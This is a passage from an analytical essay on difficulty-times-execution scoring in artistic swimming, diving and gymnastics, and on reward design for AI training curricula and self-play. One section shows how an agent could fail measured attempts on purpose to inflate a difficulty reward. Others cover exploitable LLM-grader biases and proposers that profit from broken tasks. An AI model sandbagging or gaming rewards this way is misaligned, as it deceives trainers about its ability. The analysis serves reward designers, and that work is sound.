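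Swimmers also cared more about medals than about average scores. After winning silver in the free mixed duet in Doha, Dennis González Boneu of Spain said he and his partner had raised their difficulty by five points in a year and added, "If you can't do it, you can't be on the podium." Inside Synchro's *China Makes it Seven on Final Day of Doha World Championships* (2024) also reports that Mexico's pair knew Colombia had declared more difficulty, so they raised theirs from 34.15 to 35.95 for the final and won bronze, beating Colombia by 0.70 points. With a factor of 0.5 and marks around 7.5, the extra difficulty was worth almost 7 points. Colombia also received a base mark, so the raise wasn't the only reason for the result.

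Spain's coach, Mayuko Fujiki, told *Paris 2024* (Martín, 2024) that teams used to spend the month between competitions polishing their routines, but now spent it adding difficulty, such as a fourth full turn where there had been three. She thought a team needed a safe version of its routine and a riskier one for when several countries had declared similar difficulty.

### How base marks reordered the 2024 finals

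This strategy hurt the leading teams in the technical mixed duet in Doha. China, Italy and Spain were the top three after the preliminaries, but all three received a base mark on their last hybrid in the final. Kazakhstan, which had been fourth, swam cleanly and won its first world title in any aquatic sport with 228.0050 points.

China had the highest difficulty in that final, 34.05, and finished second with 223.3166, according to World Aquatics' *Bolatova and Kim win first ever world title for Kazakhstan* (2024). Credited hybrids in the women's technical duet, which had the same factor, earned 24 to 35 points. China lost the title by less than 5 points, so it probably would have won without the base mark. Italy also lost more than 24 points for synchronisation errors and dropped to sixth.

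Mexico also received a base mark but still took bronze with 217.5192, because the base mark was on an acrobatic movement. Most acrobatic movements in the women's technical duet earned only 7 to 10 points, so a base mark on one loses far fewer points than a base mark on a hybrid. By putting a third of their difficulty into one long hybrid, teams also concentrated their risk there. The risk was greatest when that hybrid came last, since swimmers are tired by then. All three base marks in the women's technical duet were also on the final element.

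In the acrobatic team final, Mexico fell from third in the preliminaries to tenth after two base marks. Inside Synchro's *China Stays Golden in Acrobatic Team* (2024) also reports base marks for Japan, Israel and Greece, which finished seventh, ninth and twelfth. The three medallists had no base marks: China won with 244.1767 points from a difficulty of 23.95, ahead of Ukraine with 243.3167 and the United States with 242.2300. The Americans had raised their difficulty to 24.60, the highest in the field, and climbed from sixth to third mainly because the controllers credited everything this time.

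More difficulty didn't always raise scores. The Chinese twins Wang Liuyi and Wang Qianyi raised their difficulty for the free duet final but swam less cleanly, and their score fell slightly, from 250.8438 in the preliminaries to 250.7729 (Goh, 2024, *World Aquatics Championships 2024*). They still won, by less than 0.28 points.

China's coach, Zhang Xiaohuan, took the opposite approach in the technical team event. Her team had done well in the preliminaries a year earlier but less well in the finals, and she wanted to see whether execution and artistic impression could win without a large increase in difficulty. She called difficulty "a double-edged sword" in Xinhua's *Artistic swimming's new rules bring varied results at worlds* (2024). China won with 299.8712 points, ahead of Spain with 275.8925.

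That result supports Bilbao's advice, at least for the best team in the world, and so does the women's technical duet. China's two hybrids had a combined difficulty of 19.25, against 22.5 for Israel's, and earned fewer points. China still won, and its whole lead over Great Britain came from artistic impression, where it scored 104.95 to Great Britain's 98.00. Holding back on difficulty worked for swimmers who could outscore everyone on other parts of the score, which a pair with average artistic marks could not do.

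### Limits on repetition

World Aquatics had started adjusting the system before Doha. In June 2023 it cut the factor for hybrids in free routines from 1.0 to 0.5, and the factor in technical routines to 0.4. It left the number of high-level rotations unlimited.

A lower factor can't stop repetition by itself. It multiplies the score for the whole hybrid, just as a change in the unit of difficulty would, so it doesn't change whether an eleventh rotation is worth a slightly lower mark. It affects the choice only when swimmers have to give up something outside the hybrid, such as time and breath they could have used for artistic impression.

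After Doha, World Aquatics limited repetition. From March 2024, coaches could list a high-level thrust or rotation at most three times per technique in each hybrid. Inside Synchro's *Updates to the Free Hybrid Difficulty and Apnea Time Limits* (2024) explains that the rule targeted a twist in two directions that teams had been declaring repeatedly. Teams could easily get around the cap, because a fourth twist of the same level was still legal if the swimmers used a different technique. The rule therefore made hybrids more varied but not much easier.

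The revision for 2025 went further. Inside Synchro's *An Overview of the Updated Artistic Swimming Rules* (2025) lists these changes among others:

- A hybrid can contain at most five declared movements from each family, and still only three of any one technique.
- Free routines must include movements from every family, apart from connections between swimmers in solos.
- Most routines have one or two fewer elements in the same time.
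- Thrusts and spins count only if the swimmers reach a minimum height. For the hardest thrusts, the water must be at waist level.

The height rule addresses a problem that Bilbao had noticed, that excellent swimmers sank low in the water because they were trying to do too much. Judges were already supposed to give such hybrids 6 or less, but a drop from 8 to 6 is a 25% loss, which a team could cancel out with a third more difficulty. Now the hybrid drops to its base mark, and declaring more difficulty can't make up for that.

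### The factors for 2026

From the start, officials had wanted elements and artistic impression to carry roughly equal weight, but in Doha elements counted for more. World Aquatics' *Mixed Team Free Final* (2024) shows that China won with 217.0604 points for elements and 122.7000 for artistic impression, a split of 64 to 36.

World Aquatics' *2026 Artistic Swimming Routine Factors* (2026) sets a target for each event and the factors used to reach it. The artistic factors apply to the sum of three marks instead of their average.

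| Event | Target, elements / artistic | Acrobatics | Required elements | Hybrids | Choreography | Performance | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo technical | 60 / 40 | – | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Women's duet technical | 60 / 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Mixed duet technical | 60 / 40 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Team technical | 60 / 40 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
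| Acrobatic team | 60 / 40 | 0.6 | – | – | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Solo free | 50 / 50 | – | – | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Women's duet free | 50 / 50 | 0.8 | – | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Team free | 50 / 50 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Mixed duet free | 35–40 / 60–65 | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

World Aquatics kept the technical and acrobatic factors the same as in 2025 because the best routines were already close to their targets. In free routines, it raised the factor for transitions, the movements that link the elements. In the team event, it also cut the factor for hybrids from 0.3 to 0.2. The hybrid factor was 1.0 in early 2023, but part of the drop since then only offsets the higher values in the 2025 difficulty table.

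Laura De Renzis, vice-chair of the sport's technical committee, says the aim is to let teams choose their own strategy. An expressive swimmer could declare less difficulty and work on transitions, and a strong technician could do the reverse.

The artistic and element scores carry equal shares of the points, but they don't influence the ranking equally, as in gymnastics. In Doha's women's technical duet, the 12 finalists' artistic scores spanned 15 points and their element scores spanned 53. Base marks and synchronisation errors caused most of the difference between those ranges. Among the nine duets without a base mark, artistic scores spanned 12 points and element scores 17. A team that expects a rival to miss a hybrid can therefore gain more from a safe routine than from any realistic improvement in artistry.

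### Whether a product keeps the balance

Artistic swimming's first seasons of multiplied scoring suggest that multiplication alone doesn't keep difficulty and execution in balance. In 2023, teams often found it easier to make a hybrid longer than to perform it better. Officials got more variety by limiting what teams could declare, without changing the multiplication.

Multiplying difficulty by execution has caused less trouble in diving than in artistic swimming. World Aquatics' *Major Changes to the Competition Regulations (Sport)* (2026) lists no change to how officials calculate a dive's score. The ban on repeated dives is probably one reason for the difference. Another is that divers have to fit every somersault into the same short fall, so extra difficulty soon makes the entry worse, whereas artistic swimmers could make a hybrid longer. Diving officials have also had decades to adjust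 their difficulty table. The stable formula suggests that nobody has found an easy way to add difficulty, though it doesn't prove that divers choose the balance officials would like.

After the 2025 rule changes, Klara Bleyer of Germany told World Aquatics (2025) that difficulty had been the main thing the season before and that there was now a "good balance". She had just won at the World Cup in Paris, which may have influenced her view. So many rules changed together that nobody can tell which one produced the change she described.

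The changes did not remove the incentive to add difficulty, either. At the 2025 World Championships, the Chinese twins Lin Yanhan and Lin Yanjun raised their difficulty from 35.30 to 35.70 for the technical duet final. They swam less well than in the preliminaries but won silver. Inside Synchro's *Singapore 2025* (2025) called one of their required elements "frankly sloppy" but remarked that it apparently hadn't mattered much.

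World Aquatics will also have to keep cutting the factors to meet its targets, because artistic marks stop at 10 and the difficulty of a routine can keep rising. If teams raise their difficulty by 10% and get the same marks, a routine's 50-50 split becomes 52-48.

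## How difficulty is measured and how the measure is gamed

Every combination rule needs a difficulty number, and performers can exploit errors in that number as well as weaknesses in the rule. The number usually comes from one of four sources.

| Source | Main cost | Whom the number describes | How a performer can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert table | Expert work and regular revision | Everyone, with the same number | Choose tasks that are easier than their listed value |
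| Judge's impression | A judge for every attempt | What seems hard to that judge | Make the attempt look hard |
| Performer's declaration | Checks on what the performer did | One performer's plan | Claim more than they perform |
| Measured failure rate | Many attempts at each task | The agents who tried it | Fail while someone is measuring |

A difficulty table takes a lot of work to write but little to use. Its main weakness is that it gives a skill the same value for everyone. McGee (2025) notes in *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks* that a forward dive with 1½ somersaults in the pike position has a difficulty of 1.7 for both a 13-year-old and an Olympian. Anyone who finds a skill easier than its value implies can build a programme around it, as artistic swimmers did with repeated rotations.

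A judge can rate difficulty by impression, without a table, even for a skill nobody has seen before. But the judge doesn't have to list the reasons for the rating, so errors are hard to find.

Declarations are easy to collect, but checking them takes much more work. In *Judging in Rhythmic Gymnastics at Different Levels of Performance*, Leandro, Avila-Carvalho and colleagues analysed 1,152 scores for 288 routines at the 2013 world championships, which suggests that four judges scored the difficulty of each routine. In aerobic gymnastics, FIG has two difficulty judges record the whole routine and agree on one score, giving no value to an element with a fall. Weightlifting avoids most of this work because the declared weight is on the bar.

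### Harder routines and higher execution marks

Gymnastics uses separate panels to judge difficulty and execution, but Morgan and Rotthoff (2014) found in *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* that gymnasts who attempted harder routines received higher execution marks. They called this difficulty bias. One would expect lower marks, because a harder routine offers more chances to make errors.

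Morgan and Rotthoff used data from the 2009 World Championships in London, which had no team event. In a team event, coaches usually send out their weakest gymnast first and their strongest last, so if judges marked later routines more generously, they would seem to be rewarding difficulty. In London, a random draw set each country's starting positions. Morgan and Rotthoff tested whether difficulty predicted execution marks after controlling for starting position and for whether a gymnast's country had a strong medal record.

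*Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2020) repeated the test on 1,239 performances from the 2013 championships in Antwerp, which also had no team event. This time the analysis also compared each gymnast's scores across apparatus to remove differences in overall ability. For women's routines of average difficulty, execution marks rose 0.195 standard deviations per standard deviation of difficulty, or about 0.2 execution points per difficulty point on the uneven bars. For men, the estimate was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.068.

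For women, the fitted execution score rises with difficulty until two thirds of a standard deviation above average difficulty, then falls, so going from average to a full standard deviation above raises execution by only 0.05 standard deviations. When Rotthoff let the effect differ by country, the same increase in difficulty raised execution by about 0.8 standard deviations for women from the strongest countries and slightly lowered it for the others. The estimate for the strongest countries is imprecise, but it suggests that a strong reputation increases the effect of difficulty on execution scores.

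These results don't prove that judges are biased. A gymnast who is better on bars than on beam will probably attempt more on bars and also make fewer errors there, and comparing her only with herself doesn't remove that difference. Rotthoff acknowledges that the ideal test would assign difficulty at random. In the other direction, harder routines should cause more real mistakes, which would hide some of the bias. The result for men could be two effects that cancel out.

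Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, also object to treating starting order as random, because each country could still decide which of its gymnasts took which position. They add that some gymnasts in qualification care about only one apparatus and give up on another. A gymnast who performs an easy routine carelessly for this reason would produce the same pattern as difficulty bias.

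Joustra and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference between men and women. In finals from 2009 to 2017, where gymnasts performed in random order, women who performed later got higher execution marks and men did not. Women can lose up to one point for artistry on beam and up to two on floor, while men have no such deductions, so judges have more discretion when scoring women. That discretion could also let difficulty influence the execution mark.

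*Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) measured gymnastics judges' accuracy mainly by distance from the panel's median mark, which cannot detect a bias the whole panel shares. If every judge gave an extra 0.2 for a hard routine, the median would rise by 0.2 and all of them would still look accurate. The paper found that women judges, who judge nearly all women's gymnastics, were more accurate than men, but this does not rule out a shared bias toward hard routines in women's events.

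Better evidence comes from judges who disagree about the same routine. In *Cultural Bias*, Callahan, Mulholland and Rotthoff (2016) used the individual marks from 2009. Extra difficulty raised a judge's execution mark more, relative to the panel, if the judge's country had a trade agreement with the gymnast's. All six judges saw the same performance, so the gymnast's skill can't easily explain the gap. But the comparison can't measure a bias that all six share.

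### How a leak pays for difficulty twice

If execution judges add b points for each point of difficulty, the additive rule wd + q(d) becomes

(w + b)d + q(d)

For each extra unit of difficulty, the performer receives w openly and b through the execution mark. The performer's best difficulty is now the point where one more unit lowers true execution by w + b instead of w.

On the straight success curve q = 1 − d, a small leak can reverse the agent's choice under the weighted sum. With w = 0.9 and no leak, the agent picks the easiest task. A leak of b = 0.2 raises the effective weight to 1.1, so the agent picks the hardest. The product is more stable. With a leak it becomes d(1 − d + bd), and the same leak moves its peak from d = 0.5 to d = 0.625.

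If a gymnast can gain 0.4 points with a harder skill, the same leak adds 0.08. With a fall deduction of 1.0, the extra risk of falling that the gymnast can tolerate rises from 40% to 48%.

Rotthoff gives an example from 2013, when Larisa Iordache finished fourth in the women's all-around. A bars routine one standard deviation harder would have added 0.89 points for difficulty, which alone would have left her fourth. Adding the estimated rise in her execution mark would have moved her up to third. The example generously assumes that she would have made no more errors on the harder routine.

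A designer who knows b can subtract it from w. But if the leak is larger for famous performers, no single correction works for everyone, and it is better to hide the difficulty from graders where possible.

### What a diver's marks measure

McGee looked for similar patterns in about 38,000 dives from American high-school competitions on the one-metre springboard between 2017 and 2022. McGee measured a diver's competency by their average net score (the combined judges' marks before multiplication by difficulty) over all their dives and meets, leaving out failed dives. The discrepancy is the net score for one dive minus that average. A typical net score was about 16, or three marks a little above 5.

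Easy dives scored above the diver's average and hard ones below it. The median discrepancy was +1.87 at a difficulty of 1.5 and −3.04 at 3.0 or more. McGee describes this as lenient judging of easy dives and harsh judging of hard ones, the reverse of the gymnastics result. He also suspects that divers were overreaching or had practised the hard dives less. This second explanation is more convincing because competency averages a diver's easy and hard dives together, so even fair judges would produce this pattern if divers do hard dives worse.

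The discrepancies are therefore better evidence about the success curve than about the judges. A diver who averages 16 could expect roughly 17.9 × 1.5 = 27 points for the easier dive and 13.0 × 3.0 = 39 for the harder one. The marks fall by 27% while the difficulty doubles. But only the better divers attempt the hardest dives, so a beginner's marks would probably fall much more.

A diver can also use the study to find dives with generous difficulty values. The median discrepancy was +1.41 for reverse dives and −0.57 for twisting dives. A reverse 1½ somersault in the tuck position has a difficulty of 2.1, compared with 1.6 for the forward version, so the diver gets a larger multiplier for a type of dive that tends to earn good marks anyway.

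In an 11-dive meet, each diver must perform two dives from each of the five directions and can choose the eleventh freely. McGee advises choosing inward and backward dives of intermediate difficulty (1.6 to 2.2). For the free choice, McGee suggests a reverse dive of intermediate difficulty in the pike position rather than a twist.

The choice of pike is doubtful. In McGee's own model, dives of intermediate difficulty score 1.66 less in pike than in tuck, about a tenth of a typical net score, so the pike version needs about a tenth more difficulty to make up for it. The advice as a whole is meant to produce high marks relative to ability, but marks times difficulty decides meets, so a diver should compare dives by that product.

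McGee also could not identify the judges or the order in which divers competed from the data. Marks fell over the rounds in 89% of 215 meets, but divers also tended to finish with difficult dives, so the effects of fatigue and difficulty are hard to separate.

### Failure rates as a measure of difficulty

Someone who trains an AI agent often has no difficulty table, but can measure a task's difficulty by how often the agent fails it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out that this measure depends on how many attempts the agent is allowed. If an agent solves a task in 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of solving the task at least once in eight attempts.

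The failure rate also changes as the agent improves, even though the task stays the same. A statistical model can separate the two. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted one to results from 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks. It sets the chance of success at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the agent's ability and d is the task's difficulty. If an agent's ability rises by 2, its failure rate on a task can drop from 80% to 35% while d stays the same.

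A designer shouldn't use this d directly in a product. Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability to zero, so a task that the average agent usually solves has a negative difficulty, and an agent would get a negative reward for solving it. Using e^d avoids negative values, and moving the zero point then only multiplies every reward by the same constant. But e^d × p keeps rising with difficulty, so the agent would always choose the hardest task on the list. If the reward is e^(kd) × p, with k between 0 and 1, the agent chooses tasks that it solves with probability 1 − k.

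Small samples also make measured difficulty unreliable. An agent that solves a task half the time has about a 14% chance of succeeding at most twice in eight attempts. Among 100 such tasks, about 14 would therefore look much harder than they are, and a reward based on measured difficulty would be too high for them. A task with a true solve rate of 10% has a 43% chance of going unsolved in all eight attempts, which makes it look impossible.

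Krsteski and Meyer warn that their difficulty number also absorbs whether a task is feasible and how strict its checker is. A task whose checker rejects every answer will seem to be the hardest of all. If the reward pays for difficulty only on success, the agent merely wastes time on it. If the reward pays for attempts, the broken task is the best one available. (A proposer with a reward for solver failures even has a reason to write such tasks.)

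An agent can also raise a failure rate by failing on purpose. Suppose a trainer gives it eight attempts, takes the share of failures as the difficulty, and pays that amount for each success. With n successes, the total reward is

n × (1 − n/8)

An agent that could succeed every time gets a reward of 0 if it does, but 2 if it fails four times. If the trainer measures difficulty on the first attempts and rewards later ones, the agent does best by failing every measured attempt and then solving the task on the rewarded ones.

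Training won't necessarily teach this trick. When training compares each attempt with others at the same task, a success still earns more than a failure, so the agent learns to succeed. The risk is greater with an agent that understands the rule and can plan across attempts. The trainer can remove the incentive by measuring difficulty with other agents that don't share in the reward.

### Predicting difficulty without attempts

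Krsteski and Meyer estimate that measuring failure rates with ten attempts at each of 100 long tasks would take about 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), while predicting the difficulties from the task descriptions would take about 4 million.

These predictions were based on features of a language model's written reasoning about each task, such as how uncertain other models were about each next word. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation, the predictions scored 0.40 on benchmarks the predictor had partly seen and 0.23 on new ones. The length of the task description alone scored about 0.1. The predictions are accurate enough to help someone sort candidate tasks, but not to set rewards for single tasks.

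A common test would have made poor predictions look better. It measures how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, and random guessing would score 50%. Krsteski and Meyer got 72% even when they gave every task the same difficulty, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task.

Asking a model to rate a task's difficulty has also worked badly. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025), GPT-4o labeled 1,825 programming problems as easy, medium or hard. It matched the official label 38% of the time, while a much simpler model trained on explicit features of the problems reached 86%. GPT-4o is old by now, but *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar weakness using a graduate economics exam. Models could pick out the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their own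 success.

Models are also poor at estimating their own chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated how many of 1,140 Python tasks it would solve, though most were better than chance at telling which ones they could solve. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these results may understate how well a reasoning model can estimate its chances.

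A model's internal activity may contain more information about difficulty than its output does. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a linear formula could estimate the difficulty of maths problems from that activity. This method is promising for labelling a fixed set of tasks. But if a reward depended on the estimate, training might change the internal activity instead of the tasks the model chooses.

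### Graders that favour ambitious-looking answers

Language models now grade the answers of many AI systems, and like a gymnastics judge, such a grader can let difficulty affect the execution score. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes graders that favor longer and more elaborate answers even when the detail is unnecessary. Such a grader might rate a long, vague troubleshooting guide above the one command that fixes the fault. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI graders.

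*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) measured how much such preferences matter. The researchers took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and had a model rewrite the wrong answer to appeal to a particular bias while keeping it wrong. One of these biases was a preference for new or unusual information. Across seven small and mid-sized graders, the rewriting raised the average error rate from 42.5% to 49.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rise was largest in maths, at 11 percentage points, although the graders had made the fewest errors there before the rewriting.

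Stronger graders also made errors. On a harder test set that Lai and colleagues built in the same way, four of five leading models did no better than guessing. Those answers were meant to mislead, so the error rate on ordinary answers should be much lower. But an agent in training also searches for whatever raises its grade, so it may find the same weaknesses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that having a grader reason before it decides made it more robust to every bias tested.

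These experiments vary length, style and novelty, which often go with ambition, but they don't vary the difficulty of the task. A designer could do that by showing a grader the same answer, with the same errors, and changing only the stated difficulty. Any rise in the execution mark would estimate the leak b, without the self-selection that makes the gymnastics results hard to interpret.

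## Rewarding the one who sets the tasks: curricula and self-play

A trainer who runs short of tasks can have a second agent, the task-setter, write them, and the task-setter needs its own reward. The two simplest rewards both fail. Let p be the learner's true chance of solving a task. If the task-setter earns a point whenever the learner fails, its expected reward is 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0, so it does best by setting tasks the learner can't solve. If it earns a point whenever the learner succeeds, its expected reward is p, so it does best by setting trivial tasks, such as adding one and one. The learner gains almost nothing from either kind of task, because all its attempts end the same way.

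### Curriculum methods before 2025

Researchers who trained simulated robots and maze-solving agents faced this problem well before language models began writing exercises for each other. Their solutions differ mainly in what counts as evidence that a task is possible but not yet mastered.

The most direct evidence is the success rate. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a generator to produce goals, such as places for a simulated robot to reach, that satisfied

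R_min ≤ p ≤ R_max

with limits of 10% and 90%. They called these goals of intermediate difficulty. Every goal inside the band counts the same, so the method excludes the trivial and the impossible without ranking what lies between.

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) looked at change instead. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, a teacher program chooses what the student practises next, and its reward is the student's learning progress:

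r = x_new − x_old

Here x_new is the student's latest score on the task and x_old is its score the previous time it practised that task. Mastered tasks and impossible ones both give zero. The teacher chooses tasks by the size of the change, up or down, so it also returns to tasks the student has started to forget. However, the measured change is noisy. If a student passes a task about half the time, a trainer needs roughly 800 attempts before practice and 800 after it for a gain of 5 percentage points to be twice its standard error.

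In asymmetric self-play, the task-setter has to do the task first. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had one copy of an agent, Alice, act for a while and stop. A second copy, Bob, then had to repeat or undo what Alice did. Alice's reward was

r = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the steps that Alice and Bob took and γ is a scaling constant. Alice earns most from something that is quick for Alice and slow for Bob. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, describe a later version for robot arms in which the proposer simply earns a reward when the solver fails. That is the reward that normally leads to impossible tasks, but it is safe here because the proposer has already reached the goal.

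PAIRED, the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), uses two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist. The task-setter's reward is the regret, meaning the gap between their scores:

r = U_antagonist − U_protagonist

The task-setter gets no reward for a maze with no exit, where both agents score zero, or for an empty room, where both score the maximum. It gets a reward only when the antagonist manages something the protagonist can't yet do. This method requires training a second learner, and if both agents get stuck at the same level, the regret is zero even on tasks they could learn.

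Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) went back to the success rate in *No Regrets*, after finding that common estimates of regret mostly tracked how often the agent succeeded. They trained on the levels with the highest learnability score,

p(1 − p)

which is the earlier product d(1 − d) with the failure rate as the difficulty, so it peaks at p = 50%.

### Four rewards for a proposer

When language models set tasks for language models, the proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate s, measured over k attempts. Four formulas recur:

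- 1 − s, which Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, apply to questions that have passed a separate check.
- 1 − s if s is strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise 0. This is the rule of Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*.
- 1 if the outcomes are mixed, and otherwise 0, as in *Self-Questioning Language Models*.
- 1 − 2|s − ½|, which peaks when half the attempts succeed. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use this shape, but with the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer in place of s.

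The table shows the proposer's expected reward under each formula with eight attempts, with s(1 − s) for comparison. The R-Zero column uses the solve rate.

| True solve rate p | 1 − s | Absolute Zero | Flat for mixed outcomes | R-Zero shape | s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
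| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where each column peaks and how quickly it falls from there matter much more than the absolute sizes, because training methods usually rescale rewards before using them. The flat reward gives the proposer little reason to prefer a 50% task to a 25% one, whereas Absolute Zero's rule favors the 25% task.

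### How the number of attempts moves the target

Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as one that rewards moderate difficulty most. Taken literally, the formula 1 − s favours a solve rate just above zero. What keeps the proposer away from zero is the risk that all k attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k and turns a reward of 1 into 0. The expected reward is therefore

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^k

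Writing f for the failure rate 1 − p makes this f − f^k, whose slope is 1 − k × f^(k−1). The slope is zero at f = k^(−1/(k−1)), so the proposer does best with tasks whose true solve rate is

p = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1))

| Attempts per task, k | Favoured solve rate | Expected successes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 37% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 26% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 64 | 6% | 4.1 |

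A trainer who raises the number of attempts from 8 to 64 to measure difficulty better therefore also changes the proposer's target, from tasks the solver passes one time in four to tasks it passes one time in sixteen. If the solver then trains on groups of eight attempts, 59% of the groups at the new target will contain no success.

The same expression factors into f × (1 − f^(k−1)), the failure rate times the chance that at least one of k − 1 attempts succeeds. This is again difficulty times execution, but the standard for execution gets easier to meet as k grows. Absolute Zero's rule also closely resembles PAIRED's. On a pass-or-fail task, the solver's best score in k attempts minus its average score is 1 − s when some attempt succeeds and 0 when none does. The proposer's reward is therefore the solver's regret relative to its own best attempt, with no second learner to train.

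Rewarding s(1 − s) avoids the drift. Its expected value is p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/k), so the number of attempts changes the size of the reward, but the reward always peaks at a 50% solve rate. The flat reward has an expected value of 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k, which also peaks at 50%. But at k = 64 it is above 0.998 for every solve rate from 10% to 90%, so the proposer has almost no reason to prefer one task in that range over another. With only two attempts, the rewards from all the rules in the table except plain 1 − s differ only by a constant factor.

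A large k also makes tasks with faulty checkers more rewarding to propose. Suppose a task is impossible but its checker accepts a wrong answer one time in twenty. With 64 attempts under Absolute Zero's rule, the proposer's expected reward for this task is 0.91, close to the maximum of 0.92. With eight attempts it is 0.29, against a maximum of 0.65. Under s(1 − s), it is about a fifth of the maximum at any k.

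### Impossible, broken and misdescribed tasks

A reward of plain 1 − s needs some other defence against unsolvable questions, and *Search Self-play* shows how important that defence is. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer starts from a known answer, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for facts about it and writes a question. The solver first attempts the question with the proposer's search results but no search tool. If it fails, the system discards the question. Otherwise the solver tries again from scratch with the search tool, and the proposer earns 1 − s.

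Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with and without the check. Without it, training improved accuracy very little. On three sets of general questions, average accuracy rose from 48.2% to 60.0% with the check, but only to 49.5% without it. On four sets that require combining several facts, it rose from 36.5% to 41.6% with the check, but only to 36.7% without it.

The check also had a loophole. A proposer that had looked up five people could ask which of them was born earliest without naming them, a question that is easy to answer with the five biographies but impossible without them. Lu and colleagues countered this by mixing unrelated documents into the check. Using four unrelated documents gave the best results. With seven, accuracy on the multi-fact questions fell to 35.9%, slightly below the result with no check, so the gain on those questions depends on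 the number of documents, which the researchers tuned.

Absolute Zero uses Python to ensure that its tasks are solvable. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to find the true output. The solver then predicts the output, finds an input that gives it, or reconstructs the program from examples. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs. The proposer loses 1 point for an invalid proposal and earns 0 for a valid one that the solver never solves.

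That penalty shifts the target back towards easier tasks if harder programs are more likely to be invalid. With eight attempts, choosing tasks the solver passes 26% of the time instead of 50% raises the expected reward for a valid task from 0.50 to 0.65. Once the penalty is included, the change raises the overall expected reward only if the share of valid proposals falls by less than about 9% in relative terms, for example from 90% to no lower than 82%.

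Even a task that a machine has checked can be too hard for the solver. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model on planning problems, such as choosing what to produce at the lowest cost. The proposer writes a story, the matching equations and code. A standard optimisation program confirms that the equations have a best solution, but the solver sees only the story. Over 15 rounds, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems that passed this check. It solved 32.3% of them between one and six times, and 12.0% seven or eight times.

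Some of the never-solved problems were probably hard. In others, the story may have left out a constraint, making the answer impossible to recover. Both kinds produce eight failures, so the results don't distinguish them. Jiang and colleagues keep only problems with at least one success and one failure, which discards the misdescribed problems along with the very hard ones. They also don't reward the proposer for failures. Its reward is the product of a gate for valid equations, a factor for code that reproduces the right answer, and a score for how richly the constraints connect the variables. A proposer rewarded with 1 − s alone would have earned its highest reward from stories that omit a constraint.

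The same waste also arises in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), where a proposer writes formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications were valid, and screening them before the solver tried them roughly halved the compute used for attempts. Impossible specifications do little harm in this system because the solver trains only on solutions that pass. The researchers even ask for a quarter of new problems at a difficulty level labelled "impossible".

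### When nobody can check the answer

Many questions have answers that no program can check. For these questions, R-Zero and *Self-Questioning Language Models* treat the most common answer as correct. The solver earns a reward for giving that answer, and the proposer's reward depends on how strongly the answers agree.

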